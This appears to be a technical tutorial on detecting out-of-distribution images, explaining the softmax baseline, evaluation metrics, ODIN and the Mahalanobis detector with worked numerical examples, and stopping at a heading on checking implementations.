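# Detecting out-of-distribution images with ODIN, Mahalanobis distance and outlier exposure, and why the detectors lose accuracy on segmentation

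## The detection task and how a detector is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs unlike the data a machine-learning model was trained on. Most of the research concerns image classifiers. A classifier trained on ten classes, such as aeroplanes, birds and trucks, assigns one of those ten to every image, even a photograph of an apple or a square of random noise. Images like its training data are in-distribution (ID). An OOD image usually shows something from a class that was not in the training data. In this sense, a blurred or badly lit image of a training class is still ID. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), a standard benchmark for detectors, counts a blurred dog as ID for a classifier trained on dogs, because the correct class is still one of the classifier's options.

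A classifier's wrong answers are a practical concern because they come with no warning. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, gave the example of a diagnostic model that classifies cases with high confidence, including ones it should pass to a person.

### Why a fixed list of classes gives confident answers

The hidden layers of a classifier turn an image $x$ into a list of numbers. The activations of the last hidden layer, usually just "the features", $h(x)$, feed a final layer that computes one raw output per class, the logit:

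$$z_c(x) = w_c^\top h(x) + b_c$$

The softmax function then turns the $K$ logits into probabilities:

$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)}}$$

The $K$ class probabilities sum to one, so the largest can never fall below $1/K$. No class stands for "none of these". A network could in principle assign $1/K$ to every class for an unfamiliar image, but it is not ordinarily trained to do so.

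The softmax formula depends only on the differences between logits. With three classes, logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. Logits of −8, −9 and −10 give the same probabilities, so an image that fits every class badly can get the same top probability as one that fits the first class well. The exponential also magnifies the differences between logits. Tripling the gaps, to logits of 6, 3 and 0, raises the top probability to 95%. Hendrycks and Gimpel blamed the exponential's fast growth for the high probabilities that networks give on unfamiliar inputs.

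Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved the stronger result that scaling up almost any input drives a ReLU network's top probability towards 100%. ReLUs are units that pass positive numbers through and replace negative ones with zero. A network built from them divides the space of possible inputs into finitely many regions, and inside each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant. As an input is multiplied by a growing factor $\alpha$, it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From there each logit changes linearly with $\alpha$ at its own rate, so the gap between the largest and the rest grows without limit. Dividing all the logits by a constant doesn't help, because the gap still grows. The proof needs the mild condition that no two classes have identical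 slopes in such a region.

But pixel values have a fixed range, which limits $\alpha$, and Hein and colleagues concede that the theorem does not directly apply to images. It is better read as a warning about the architecture. Networks that instead score an input by its distance to stored training points give nearly uniform probabilities far from the data, so classifiers are not inevitably overconfident there.

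### A score, a threshold and the 2016 baseline

A detector adds two things to a trained classifier: a score $S(x)$ and a threshold $\delta$. If $S(x) > \delta$, the classifier's answer stands. Otherwise the detector flags the image as OOD. (Some authors flip the sign so that a high score means OOD, which changes nothing.)

Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed about the simplest score there is, in a paper that other authors usually cite by its 2017 conference date. It is the probability of the predicted class, the maximum softmax probability or MSP:

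$$S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_c \, p_c(x)$$

The method's inventors found that the predicted class's probability can't be taken at face value for outliers, but that a threshold on it can still separate many of them from ordinary images. When they fed Gaussian noise to a classifier of handwritten digits (trained on the MNIST dataset), the predicted digit got an average probability of 91%. Real digits tended to get more, and a random real digit outranked a random noise image 90% of the time. They also tested pictures of scenes as outliers for a classifier trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The outliers averaged 72%, and a random CIFAR-10 image outranked a random outlier 95% of the time. For CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, the figures were 56% and 91%.

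The MSP needs no retraining and no computation beyond the ordinary run of the classifier. Five years later, *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described it as a general-purpose baseline that is not trivial to beat.

### AUROC, FPR95 and average precision

Accuracy is a poor measure of a detector. If one image in a hundred is an outlier, a detector that never flags anything is right 99% of the time. Accuracy also depends on the chosen threshold. Researchers therefore usually report some of the following measures, each of which requires calling one class "positive" and the other "negative".

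AUROC is the area under the curve that plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold slides from one end to the other. It equals the chance that a random ID image outscores a random OOD image, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = P\big(S(x_{\text{ID}}) > S(x_{\text{OOD}})\big)$$

Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%. FPR95 is the share of the negative class wrongly flagged as positive at a single threshold, the one that catches 95% of the positive class.

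Average precision (AP) is computed from a list of images ranked from most to least positive-looking. It is the mean of the precisions at each true positive in the list, where precision is the fraction of images up to that point that are positive. AP is nearly equal to the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). A random ordering has an AP of roughly the positives' share of the test set, so AP drops as positives get rarer. This matters a good deal when the outliers are a few pixels in a street scene.

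Suppose ten ID images get these MSP scores:

0.99, 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94, 0.92, 0.89, 0.85, 0.78, 0.52

and ten OOD images get these:

0.90, 0.81, 0.73, 0.66, 0.60, 0.55, 0.48, 0.43, 0.37, 0.31

ID is the positive class. Since 95% of ten images is 9.5, the detector has to accept all ten ID images, so the threshold is just below the lowest ID score, 0.52. Six of the ten OOD images score above the threshold (0.55 to 0.90), so FPR95 is 60%.

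AUROC is the fraction of ID-OOD image pairs in which the ID image scores higher. Here there are 100 pairs. The six ID images with scores from 0.99 to 0.92 outscore all ten OOD images, which gives 60 pairs. The ID images at 0.89 and 0.85 outscore nine each, the one at 0.78 outscores eight, and the one at 0.52 outscores four. The total is 60 + 18 + 8 + 4 = 90 pairs, so the AUROC is 90%.

A single ID image, with a score of 0.52, accounts for most of the false positives. Without it, the threshold rises to 0.78 and only two outliers get through, so FPR95 falls from 60% to 20%, while AUROC rises only from 90% to 96%. FPR95 depends on the tail of the ID scores, which makes it unstable on small test sets.

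### What the baseline lets through

A detector with a high AUROC can still miss many outliers. In *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) tested the MSP on a DenseNet, a common type of convolutional network, trained on CIFAR-10. Their outliers included crops from Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 200 mostly everyday object classes. The AUROC on these crops was 95.3%, which is excellent by a debatable rule of thumb from Hendrycks and Gimpel. But at the threshold where the detector accepted 95% of CIFAR-10 images, it also accepted 34.7% of the crops. When the network was trained on CIFAR-100 instead, the detector at the equivalent threshold accepted 82.2% of whole Tiny ImageNet images shrunk to size and 95.4% of Gaussian noise images.

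Part of the reason is that MSP measures doubt between the known classes, and difficult ID images produce a lot of it. The CIFAR-100 DenseNet misclassified 22.4% of its ID test images. A threshold that rejects only 5% of the test images must therefore accept more than three quarters of the misclassified ones, even if every rejected image is an error. In Hendrycks and Gimpel's CIFAR-100 experiment, the average top probability was 66% for misclassified images and 77% for Gaussian noise. Any threshold lenient enough to accept the misclassified images will also accept most of the noise.

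How much a detector misses also depends on how closely the outliers resemble the training classes. Researchers call outliers near-OOD if they resemble those classes and far-OOD if they don't. In Zhang and colleagues' benchmark, the near-OOD images for a CIFAR-10 classifier come from CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, and the far-OOD images are handwritten digits, house numbers (the SVHN dataset), textures and scenes. The benchmark leaves out 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 scene images because they overlap with the ID classes, and a detector that correctly accepted them as ID would be marked wrong. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses this grouping.

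Similarity of meaning was too hard to define for ImageNet's thousand classes, so Zhang and colleagues grouped the outlier sets by how badly existing detectors did on them. Near outliers for ImageNet are therefore harder by definition.

On the CIFAR sets, the MSP doesn't consistently detect far images better than near ones. *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018) reports that a CIFAR-10 classifier reached an AUROC of 91.8% against house numbers and 87.9% against CIFAR-100, which is the expected order. But the AUROC fell to 79.9% against noise in which every value is either −1 or 1, even though such noise looks nothing like a photograph. The CIFAR-100 classifier also did slightly better against CIFAR-10 images (75.4%) than against house numbers (71.4%). Whether an image is near or far therefore doesn't reliably predict whether a given score will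 miss it.

### Three methods in eighteen months

Three papers proposed what became the standard early improvements on the MSP, and each intervenes at a different place in the classifier.

- ODIN (June 2017), from Liang and colleagues, changes the output, by dividing the logits by a large constant before the softmax, and the input, by nudging the pixels in the direction that raises the score.
- The Mahalanobis detector (July 2018), from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, moves the score into feature space, where it measures how far an image lies from the nearest class of training images.
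- Outlier exposure (December 2018), from Hendrycks and colleagues, changes the training, by showing the network a large set of auxiliary outlier images and rewarding it for being unsure about them.

ODIN and Mahalanobis distance still have trouble with near outliers, which resemble the training images. *Shifting Transformation Learning for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) tested both with CIFAR-10 as the training set. When the outliers changed from house numbers to CIFAR-100, detection performance dropped by 10.6% for ODIN and 10.9% for Mahalanobis.

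### Which class counts as positive

The FPR95 and AUPR figures in the three papers' tables can't be compared directly, because the papers don't all use the same class as the positive one.

Liang and colleagues count ID images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of OOD images the detector wrongly accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images. Hendrycks and colleagues count OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images the detector wrongly flags when it detects 95% of OOD images. They also test with one OOD image for every five ID images, whereas Liang and colleagues use roughly equal numbers.

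Treating OOD as positive lowers FPR95 from 60% to 40% on the twenty scores from the worked example. The detector has to catch all ten outliers, so it flags every image scoring 0.90 or lower, including four ID images (0.89, 0.85, 0.78 and 0.52). Counting every ID image five times gives the one-to-five ratio of OOD to ID images.

| Same twenty scores | ID positive, 10 ID and 10 OOD | OOD positive, 10 ID and 10 OOD | OOD positive, 50 ID and 10 OOD |
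|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| FPR95 | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Average precision | 92% | 90% | 71% |
| Average precision of a random ranking | about 50% | about 50% | about 17% |

Published FPR95 figures can measure different errors. For the MSP on CIFAR-10, Liang and colleagues report an FPR95 of 34.7% against Tiny ImageNet crops, which is the share of outliers the detector missed. Hendrycks and colleagues report an average of 34.9% over eight outlier sets, but their figure is the share of in-distribution images wrongly flagged as outliers. The close match is therefore not a replication.

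AUPR misleads in the other direction. Both papers tested the MSP on CIFAR-10 against LSUN, a set of scene photographs, using similar 40-layer Wide ResNets. Liang and colleagues' network had an AUROC of 84.7% on shrunken LSUN images and an AUPR of 85.3% with outliers as positive. Hendrycks and colleagues' network had a higher AUROC, 89.1%, but an AUPR of only 58.6%. Most of the drop in AUPR has to come from outliers being rarer in their test.

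Like Liang and colleagues in the ODIN paper, Lee and colleagues treat ID images as positive. They report the true negative rate at 95% true positive rate, which is 100% minus Liang and colleagues' FPR95. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive and credit the convention to Hendrycks and Gimpel, but Hendrycks and Gimpel labelled ID images positive in their vision experiments, then reported AUPR with each class as positive, giving the chance level beside each figure. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive, so it is the only measure that can be compared across these papers, and only for the same network and the same outliers.

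## Running ODIN: temperature scaling and input preprocessing

ODIN computes the maximum softmax probability (MSP) after dividing the logits by a large constant, the temperature, and slightly changing the image's pixel values. Neither step changes the network's weights, so ODIN can run on a classifier that somebody else trained, as long as the user can compute gradients through it.

### The procedure

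With a temperature $T$, the softmax becomes

$$p_c(x;T) = \frac{e^{z_c(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{z_j(x)/T}}$$

and the score is the largest of these probabilities, $S(x;T) = \max_c p_c(x;T)$. Setting $T=1$ gives back the MSP. For each image:

1. Run the image $x$ through the classifier and record the predicted class $\hat y$.
2. Divide the logits by $T$, apply the softmax and take the logarithm of the top probability, $\log S(x;T)$.
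3. Backpropagate from $\log S(x;T)$ to the image. This gives a gradient for every colour value of every pixel, which is the rate at which the log-score changes as that value increases.
4. Raise each value with a positive gradient by a small amount $\varepsilon$, and lower each value with a negative gradient by $\varepsilon$: $$\tilde x = x + \varepsilon \,\text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \log S(x;T)\big)$$
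5. Run the altered image $\tilde x$ through the classifier and compute $S(\tilde x;T)$.
6. If $S(\tilde x;T) > \delta$, accept the class from step 1. Otherwise flag the image as OOD.

Liang and colleagues write step 4 with two minus signs, which cancel. The sign is worth checking in any implementation, because a step in the opposite direction lowers the score.

ODIN needs two forward passes and one backward pass per image, while the MSP needs one forward pass. With $\varepsilon = 0$, steps 3 to 5 are unnecessary and ODIN also needs only one forward pass. The predicted class always comes from the unaltered image, so ODIN doesn't change the classifier's predictions.

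Step 4 is close to an adversarial attack run in reverse. In the fast gradient sign attack, which Goodfellow and colleagues published in 2015, the attacker shifts every pixel in the direction that lowers the probability of the image's true label, so that the network makes a mistake. ODIN shifts pixels to raise the probability of whichever class the network already predicts, so it needs no label. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical shift of $\varepsilon = 0.0014$ is only about a third of one brightness level in an 8-bit image.

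### What a high temperature does to the ranking

Suppose a four-class classifier gives an ID image the logits (8, 5, 1, 0) and an OOD image the logits (5, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9). Without any input step, their scores at different temperatures are:

| Temperature | ID image | OOD image | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9514 | 0.9526 | OOD |
| 2 | 0.7864 | 0.7214 | ID |
| 10 | 0.3722 | 0.3343 | ID |
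| 100 | 0.26137 | 0.25777 | ID |
| 1000 | 0.25113 | 0.25077 | ID |

At $T=1$ the outlier scores higher than the ID image, so any threshold that accepts the ID image also accepts the outlier. Higher temperatures reverse the order. They also push every score towards 1/4, but this doesn't affect detection, which depends only on the ranking.

To see where the change comes from, write $\Delta_c = z_{\hat y} - z_c$ for the gap between the top logit and the logit of class $c$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by $e^{z_{\hat y}/T}$ gives

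$$S(x;T) = \frac{1}{\sum_{c=1}^{K} e^{-\Delta_c/T}}$$

The ID image has gaps of 3, 7 and 8. At $T=1$, the gap of 3 adds 0.050 to the denominator and the other two together add only 0.001, so the MSP depends almost entirely on the gap to the runner-up.

At a large $T$ the exponents are small, and the first terms of a Taylor expansion, $e^{-\Delta/T} \approx 1 - \Delta/T + \Delta^2/2T^2$, are accurate. Liang and colleagues' expansion then becomes, after some rearranging,

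$$S(x;T) \approx \frac{1}{K - \frac{K-1}{T}\left(U_1 - \frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

where $U_1$ is the mean of the $K-1$ gaps and $U_2$ is the mean of their squares. A larger $U_1$ raises the score and a larger $U_2$ lowers it, but the $U_2$ penalty shrinks as $T$ grows. In the example, $U_1$ is 6 for the ID image and 4.1 for the outlier, while $U_2$ is 40.7 and 16.8. At $T=10$ the penalty takes 2.03 off the ID image's 6 and 0.84 off the outlier's 4.1. At $T=1000$ it takes off 0.02 and 0.01, so the mean gap decides the order.

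On their CIFAR-10 DenseNet, Liang and colleagues found that ID images tend to have a larger $U_1$ than outliers. Among images with the same $U_1$, ID images also tend to have a larger $U_2$, so their lower logits are more spread out. For a photograph of a dog, the "cat" logit was close to the "dog" logit and the vehicle logits were far below, whereas a Tiny ImageNet crop had one high logit and the rest were close together. The $U_2$ penalty therefore lowers the scores of ID images more, and a large $T$ removes it.

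This account only works for large $T$. At $T=1$ the approximation gives the ID image a score of about 0.02 instead of the true 0.95, so it can't explain how the MSP behaves. The runner-up effect is a better explanation at $T=1$. Suppose a third image shows an ID animal that could be either of two classes, with logits (8, 7.9, 0, 0). Its MSP is 0.52, far below the outlier's 0.95. But its mean gap is 5.4, above the outlier's 4.1, so at $T=1000$ it ranks as more familiar than the outlier. Doubt between two known classes, which causes so many false alarms with the MSP, affects only one of the gaps in $U_1$.

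The same property can make near outliers harder to detect, because an unfamiliar object that looks like two or three known classes can also have a large mean gap.

Even at a high temperature, ODIN's score still depends partly on how hard an image is to classify, not just on whether it is out of distribution. When Liang and colleagues set ODIN's threshold to accept 80% of CIFAR-10 test images, the DenseNet correctly classified up to 98.5% of the accepted images and about 82% of the rejected ones.

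In the ODIN experiments, raising the temperature beyond about 100 made little further difference. The ODIN paper also proves that, without the input step, the detection error settles at a constant that depends on the distribution of $U_1$, the average gap between the largest logit and the others. So a user who wants only the temperature half of ODIN can skip the softmax and rank images by $U_1$ directly. This also avoids ties caused by rounding. With four classes, the top softmax scores at $T=1000$ are just above 0.25, where neighbouring 16-bit numbers are 0.00024 apart, so many images would get the same score.

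With two classes there is only one gap between logits, and the score rises with that gap at every temperature, so temperature scaling can't change the ranking of images.

### The same formula in calibration

Temperature scaling is also used to calibrate classifiers, at much lower temperatures than ODIN's. A classifier is calibrated if, out of 100 predictions made with 80% confidence, about 80 are correct. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) found that modern networks are usually overconfident. They corrected this by choosing the single $T$ that maximizes the likelihood of the correct labels on a held-out set of ID images. The predicted classes stay the same, because dividing every logit by the same number doesn't change which is largest.

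For a 40-layer DenseNet on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling cut the average difference between confidence and accuracy from 10.37% to 1.18%. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) used the same method to compare newer models, because differences in overall confidence can otherwise hide trends in calibration.

ODIN's temperature is too high to give calibrated probabilities. Liang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 DenseNet classifies 95.2% of test images correctly, but at $T=1000$ an image whose top logit exceeds the others by an average of 10 gets a top probability of only 10.09%, which is far too low as a confidence. A system that needs both a confidence and an OOD flag should compute them separately from the same logits, using a mild $T$ for the confidence and a large $T$ for the flag.

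### Why the input step can widen the gap

Suppose an image had just three colour values, with gradients of 2, −1 and 0.5. Step 4 moves them by $+\varepsilon$, $-\varepsilon$ and $+\varepsilon$, so the log-score rises by about $2\varepsilon + \varepsilon + 0.5\varepsilon = 3.5\varepsilon$. In general, the rise is $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the gradient's absolute values, its 1-norm:

$$\log S(\tilde x;T) \approx \log S(x;T) + \varepsilon \,\big\lVert \nabla_x \log S(x;T) \big\rVert_1$$

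To first order, the step raises the score of every image, including outliers, so it helps only if it raises ID scores more. Liang and colleagues found that it usually does. At $T=1000$, CIFAR-10 images tended to have larger gradient norms than images from most of the outlier sets. When they compared ID and OOD images with equal scores, the ID images also had larger gradient norms on average, both at $T=1000$ and at $T=1$.

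At a large $T$, the step in effect raises the mean gap $U_1$. As an invented example, suppose an ID image and an outlier both have a mean gap of 5, and the gradient of that gap has a 1-norm of 1,000 for the ID image and 400 for the outlier. With $\varepsilon = 0.0014$, the gaps grow to 6.4 and 5.56, so a threshold between those values now separates the two images.

The temperature also affects the gradient itself. Differentiating the log-score gives

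$$\nabla_x \log S(x;T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{c \neq \hat y} p_c(x;T)\, \nabla_x \Delta_c(x)$$

which is a sum of the gradients of the gaps, weighted by the probabilities of the classes that lost. When the top probability is 99.9% at $T=1$, those weights add up to only 0.001, so a very confident prediction tends to have a small gradient. At $T=1000$ in a ten-class problem they add up to about 0.9 for every image. The factor $1/T$ makes the whole gradient smaller, but step 4 uses only its sign.

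A large $\varepsilon$ makes detection worse. Liang and colleagues suggest that this is because the omitted second-order and higher terms of the expansion are no longer negligible. With a large step, the gradient at the original image may poorly predict the change in score, so the ID image's larger gradient no longer guarantees a larger increase.

Liang and colleagues observed that ID images have larger gradients and called for a better understanding of why. The expansion therefore explains how preprocessing works on networks with this property, but it doesn't show that every network has it.

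### The 2017 results

ODIN's best-known result is on the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, where it cut the FPR95 against Tiny ImageNet crops from 34.7% with the MSP to 4.3%. The table lists that result with less favourable ones from Liang and colleagues' paper, again with ID as the positive class.

| Network | Trained on | Outliers | FPR95, MSP → ODIN | AUROC, MSP → ODIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% → 4.3% | 95.3% → 99.1% |
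| WRN-28-10 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 38.9% → 23.4% | 92.9% → 94.2% |
| WRN-40-4 | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 49.8% → 36.7% | 87.3% → 89.3% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 67.8% → 17.3% | 83.0% → 97.1% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 82.2% → 44.3% | 70.4% → 90.7% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 57.1% → 47.2% | 89.0% → 89.8% |
| DenseNet | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 81.8% → 81.4% | 76.1% → 76.7% |
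| DenseNet | 80 classes of CIFAR-100 | the other 20 classes | 84.1% → 81.1% | 76.6% → 77.8% |

WRN stands for Wide ResNet, and the two numbers are its depth and width. Liang and colleagues chose $T$ and $\varepsilon$ on 1,000 images held out from each outlier set, so these figures may be too optimistic. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) later chose $\varepsilon$ without outlier data.

The gain from ODIN depends heavily on the network. On the same CIFAR-10 test, ODIN removed nearly nine tenths of the DenseNet's false positives but only about a quarter of the WRN-40-4's. The WRN-40-4 was the slightly more accurate classifier, at 95.7%, so poor classification can't explain its smaller gain. On the WRN-28-10, with shrunken Tiny ImageNet images as the OOD set, ODIN cut the FPR95 from 45.6% to 25.5% but also reduced the AUPR with ID images as positive from 89.7% to 89.0%.

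Lee, Lee and colleagues (2017), who later invented the Mahalanobis detector, objected to this dependence on the network in *Training Confidence-Calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples*. They argued that detectors such as the MSP and ODIN fail unless training has already given ID images and outliers different top probabilities. Their ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 classifier, a VGGNet, was a weak starting point. At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the MSP caught 14.0% of the LSUN scene photographs with this VGGNet, but about 66% of shrunken LSUN images with Liang and colleagues' DenseNet.

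The last three rows of the table are for near outliers, where ODIN adds little. Liang and colleagues investigated this using the DenseNet trained on 80 classes of CIFAR-100. They measured how far each set of outliers was from the training classes with the maximum mean discrepancy, a statistical distance between two collections of images. ODIN's FPR95 was higher for the sets closer to the training classes. It was 22.7% for cropped Tiny ImageNet images (distance 0.40), 46.3% for shrunken ones (0.095) and 81.1% for the 20 held-out classes (0.057). Crops are probably easier to detect because they show only a patch of an object or scene, while a shrunken photograph keeps the overall layout that CIFAR images also have.

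In one example of this failure, the network's logits for a red pepper, a held-out class, looked much like its logits for an apple, a training class. In both cases the second and third logits were close to the first. The red pepper lacks the pattern that temperature scaling relies on, one high logit with the rest roughly equal, so changing the temperature does little to separate the two images.

### How much each half contributes

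Liang and colleagues also took the settings tuned on one outlier set and tested them on the others, and this makes it possible to separate the two halves. For the CIFAR-10 DenseNet, tuning on LSUN crops gave $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0$, so those results come from temperature alone. Tuning on Tiny ImageNet crops gave $T=1000$ and $\varepsilon=0.0014$. The resulting FPR95 figures are:

| Outliers for the CIFAR-10 DenseNet | MSP | Temperature only | Temperature and input step |
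|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7% | 6.6% | 4.3% |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 40.7% | 14.9% | 7.5% |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3% | 8.1% | 13.8% |
| LSUN, shrunk | 33.6% | 10.4% | 4.8% |
| iSUN (scene photographs) | 37.2% | 12.6% | 6.3% |

Temperature scaling accounts for most of the improvement here. Input preprocessing removes about half of the remaining errors on the three sets of shrunken images but adds errors on the LSUN crops. Anyone short of computing time could reasonably skip it.

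When the outliers are noise, input preprocessing can instead matter more than temperature scaling. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-100, with Gaussian noise as the outliers, tuning left the temperature at 1 and chose $\varepsilon=0.0028$, so preprocessing alone reduced the FPR95 from 95.4% to 0.2%.

For the 20 held-out CIFAR-100 classes, tuning gave $T=1$ and $\varepsilon=0.0002$, which is nearly the plain MSP. No temperature in the search, which went up to 1000, did better than leaving the logits unscaled, so ODIN's small gain there comes entirely from the very small input step.

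### Later tests of the input step

Input preprocessing has been less useful on larger images. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) ran ODIN on classifiers trained on ImageNet's thousand classes. Preprocessing brought no further improvement, so they set $\varepsilon=0$. With temperature scaling alone, ODIN lowered the average FPR95 over four outlier sets from 77.0% to 73.0% on a large ResNet, and from 64.5% to 53.2% on a DenseNet.

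They also compared ODIN with the energy score, which Liu and colleagues proposed in 2020. The score is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits, and it needs one forward pass and no tuning. Energy did slightly better than ODIN on both ImageNet networks. On a small ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN did use the input step, which adds two passes through the network. Its average FPR95 was 39.1%, only 0.6 points lower than energy's 39.7%, while the MSP's was 60.5%.

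ODIN did worse than the MSP baseline in one of Huang and colleagues' tests, which used a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and house numbers as outliers. The FPR95 rose from 86.3% to 94.8%, and the AUROC fell from 72.6% to 66.9%. Their $\varepsilon$ was 0.004, the largest value in Liang and colleagues' search, so the step may have been too big for this network. The energy score had a better AUROC than the MSP, at 76.4%, but a worse FPR95, at 89.0%.

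Other work complicates the idea that ID images have larger gradients. Huang and colleagues measured gradients with respect to the weights of the last layer, at $T=1$ and with the predicted class as the target, and found that ID images had *smaller* gradients. This doesn't contradict the ODIN paper. The 1-norm of that gradient works out as

$$\frac{2}{T}\,\lVert h(x)\rVert_1\,\big(1 - p_{\hat y}(x;T)\big)$$

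so at $T=1$ a confident prediction makes it small. At $T=1000$ the last factor is nearly the same for every image, and the norm depends on the size of the features, which Huang and colleagues found to be larger for ID images. The effect could change direction with the temperature alone.

Whether ID or OOD images give larger gradients also depends on the loss. Huang and colleagues based their detector, GradNorm, on the finding that ID images give larger weight gradients when the target is a uniform distribution over the classes. *Probing the Purview of Neural Networks via Gradient Analysis* (2023) reports larger weight gradients for OOD images, using "confounding" labels in place of ordinary class labels.

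A more basic objection is that detectors may not need gradients at all. In *How Useful are Gradients for OOD Detection Really?*, Igoe, Chung and colleagues (2022) noted that GradNorm's score is the product of the size of the features and the distance between the predicted probabilities and a uniform distribution, both available from a single forward pass. They tested gradient-based scores on six pairings of handwritten digits, house numbers and CIFAR-10. GradNorm in its usual last-layer form had an average AUROC of 0.906. The distance from uniform alone reached 0.935, higher than every gradient-based score they tested.

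That ranking may not hold on larger problems. On ImageNet, Huang and colleagues found that the distance from uniform alone had an FPR95 of 73.2%, against 54.7% for the full product. Igoe and colleagues also tested gradients with respect to weights, whereas ODIN uses gradients with respect to pixels, so their result doesn't directly refute the input step. But it is a reason to require that a gradient-based method beat the best score from a forward pass, and in Huang and colleagues' results ODIN mostly doesn't.

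Neither half of ODIN helps with an unusual input that the network places far from its decision boundary, because such an input has a large gap between its logits. Park, Hong and colleagues (2021), in *Natural Attribute-Based Shift Detection*, showed this with data that drifts gradually while the classes stay the same. (Benchmarks would usually count such data as ID, but the effect on the score is the same.) They trained one network to classify the gender of 26-year-olds from photographs of their faces. Pictures of younger people were closer to the boundary between the two classes, and both ODIN and the MSP detected them. Another network classified the sentiment of book reviews from 2005. Later reviews were farther from the boundary, the network was more confident about them, and the AUROC of both detectors fell below 50%. Since both tasks have two classes, temperature could not have changed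 either ranking, and input preprocessing wasn't enough to bring ODIN's AUROC on the reviews back up to 50%.

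## Fitting and running the Mahalanobis detector

The softmax only compares classes with each other, so it can give a high score to an unfamiliar image whose features are far from all the training data but clearly on one class's side of the decision boundary. The Mahalanobis detector instead measures how far an image's features are from those of the training images. It uses a mean for each class and one covariance matrix, shared by all classes, for the spread around the means. It flags an image whose features are far from every mean.

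Like ODIN, the Mahalanobis detector works on a classifier that somebody else trained, but it also needs access to the activations of the hidden layers and a labelled set of training images.

### The procedure

Lee and colleagues fit the basic detector in one pass over the $N$ training images:

1. Run each training image $x_i$ through the network and record its features $h(x_i)$ and its label $y_i$.
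2. Average the features of the $N_c$ images in each class $c$: $$\hat\mu_c = \frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} h(x_i)$$
3. Subtract each image's class mean from its features, and compute one covariance matrix from all the differences: $$\hat\Sigma = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{c=1}^{K}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}\big(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)\big(h(x_i)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top$$

The covariance matrix has one row and one column per feature. Each diagonal entry is a feature's variance around the class means, and each of the other entries measures how two features vary together.

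To score a test image $x$:

1. Compute its squared Mahalanobis distance to every class mean: $$d_c^2(x) = \big(h(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)^\top \hat\Sigma^{-1}\big(h(x)-\hat\mu_c\big)$$
2. Take the smallest of these and put a minus sign in front, so that familiar images score high: $$M(x) = -\min_c d_c^2(x)$$
3. If $M(x) > \delta$, accept the classifier's answer. Otherwise flag the image as OOD.

The threshold $\delta$ should come from held-out ID images. The network has already fitted its training images, so their features tend to lie closer to the class means than those of new images do.

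In the paper's published NIPS (2018) reviews, a reviewer asked why all the classes share one covariance matrix. One practical reason is that a single class can have too few images to estimate its own. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class, and the ResNet in the experiments has 512 features. A 512-by-512 covariance matrix estimated from 500 images has no inverse, so step 1 of the scoring would fail. Pooling all 50,000 training images usually avoids this.

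### What the covariance adds

Suppose an image has only two features, and a class has mean (0, 0) and covariance diag(4, 0.25). The standard deviations are then 2 and 0.5. The points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in ordinary Euclidean distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are

$$\frac{2^2}{4}+\frac{0^2}{0.25}=1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{0^2}{4}+\frac{2^2}{0.25}=16$$

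So (2, 0) is one standard deviation away and (0, 2) is four. If the class were Gaussian, 61% of its members would have a larger Mahalanobis distance than (2, 0), but only about one in 3,000 would have a larger distance than (0, 2).

When features are correlated, the same sum works along the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, which are the perpendicular directions along which the data vary independently of each other (in the sense of having no correlation). Kamoi and Kobayashi (2020), in *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?*, write the squared distance as

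$$d^2 = \sum_j \frac{y_j^2}{\lambda_j}$$

where $y_j$ is the displacement from the mean along direction $j$ and $\lambda_j$ is the variance in that direction. A small displacement counts heavily where the training images hardly vary. On a ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with house numbers as outliers, they measured an AUROC of 93.9% for the Mahalanobis distance and 89.3% for the Euclidean distance.

### Checking an implementation

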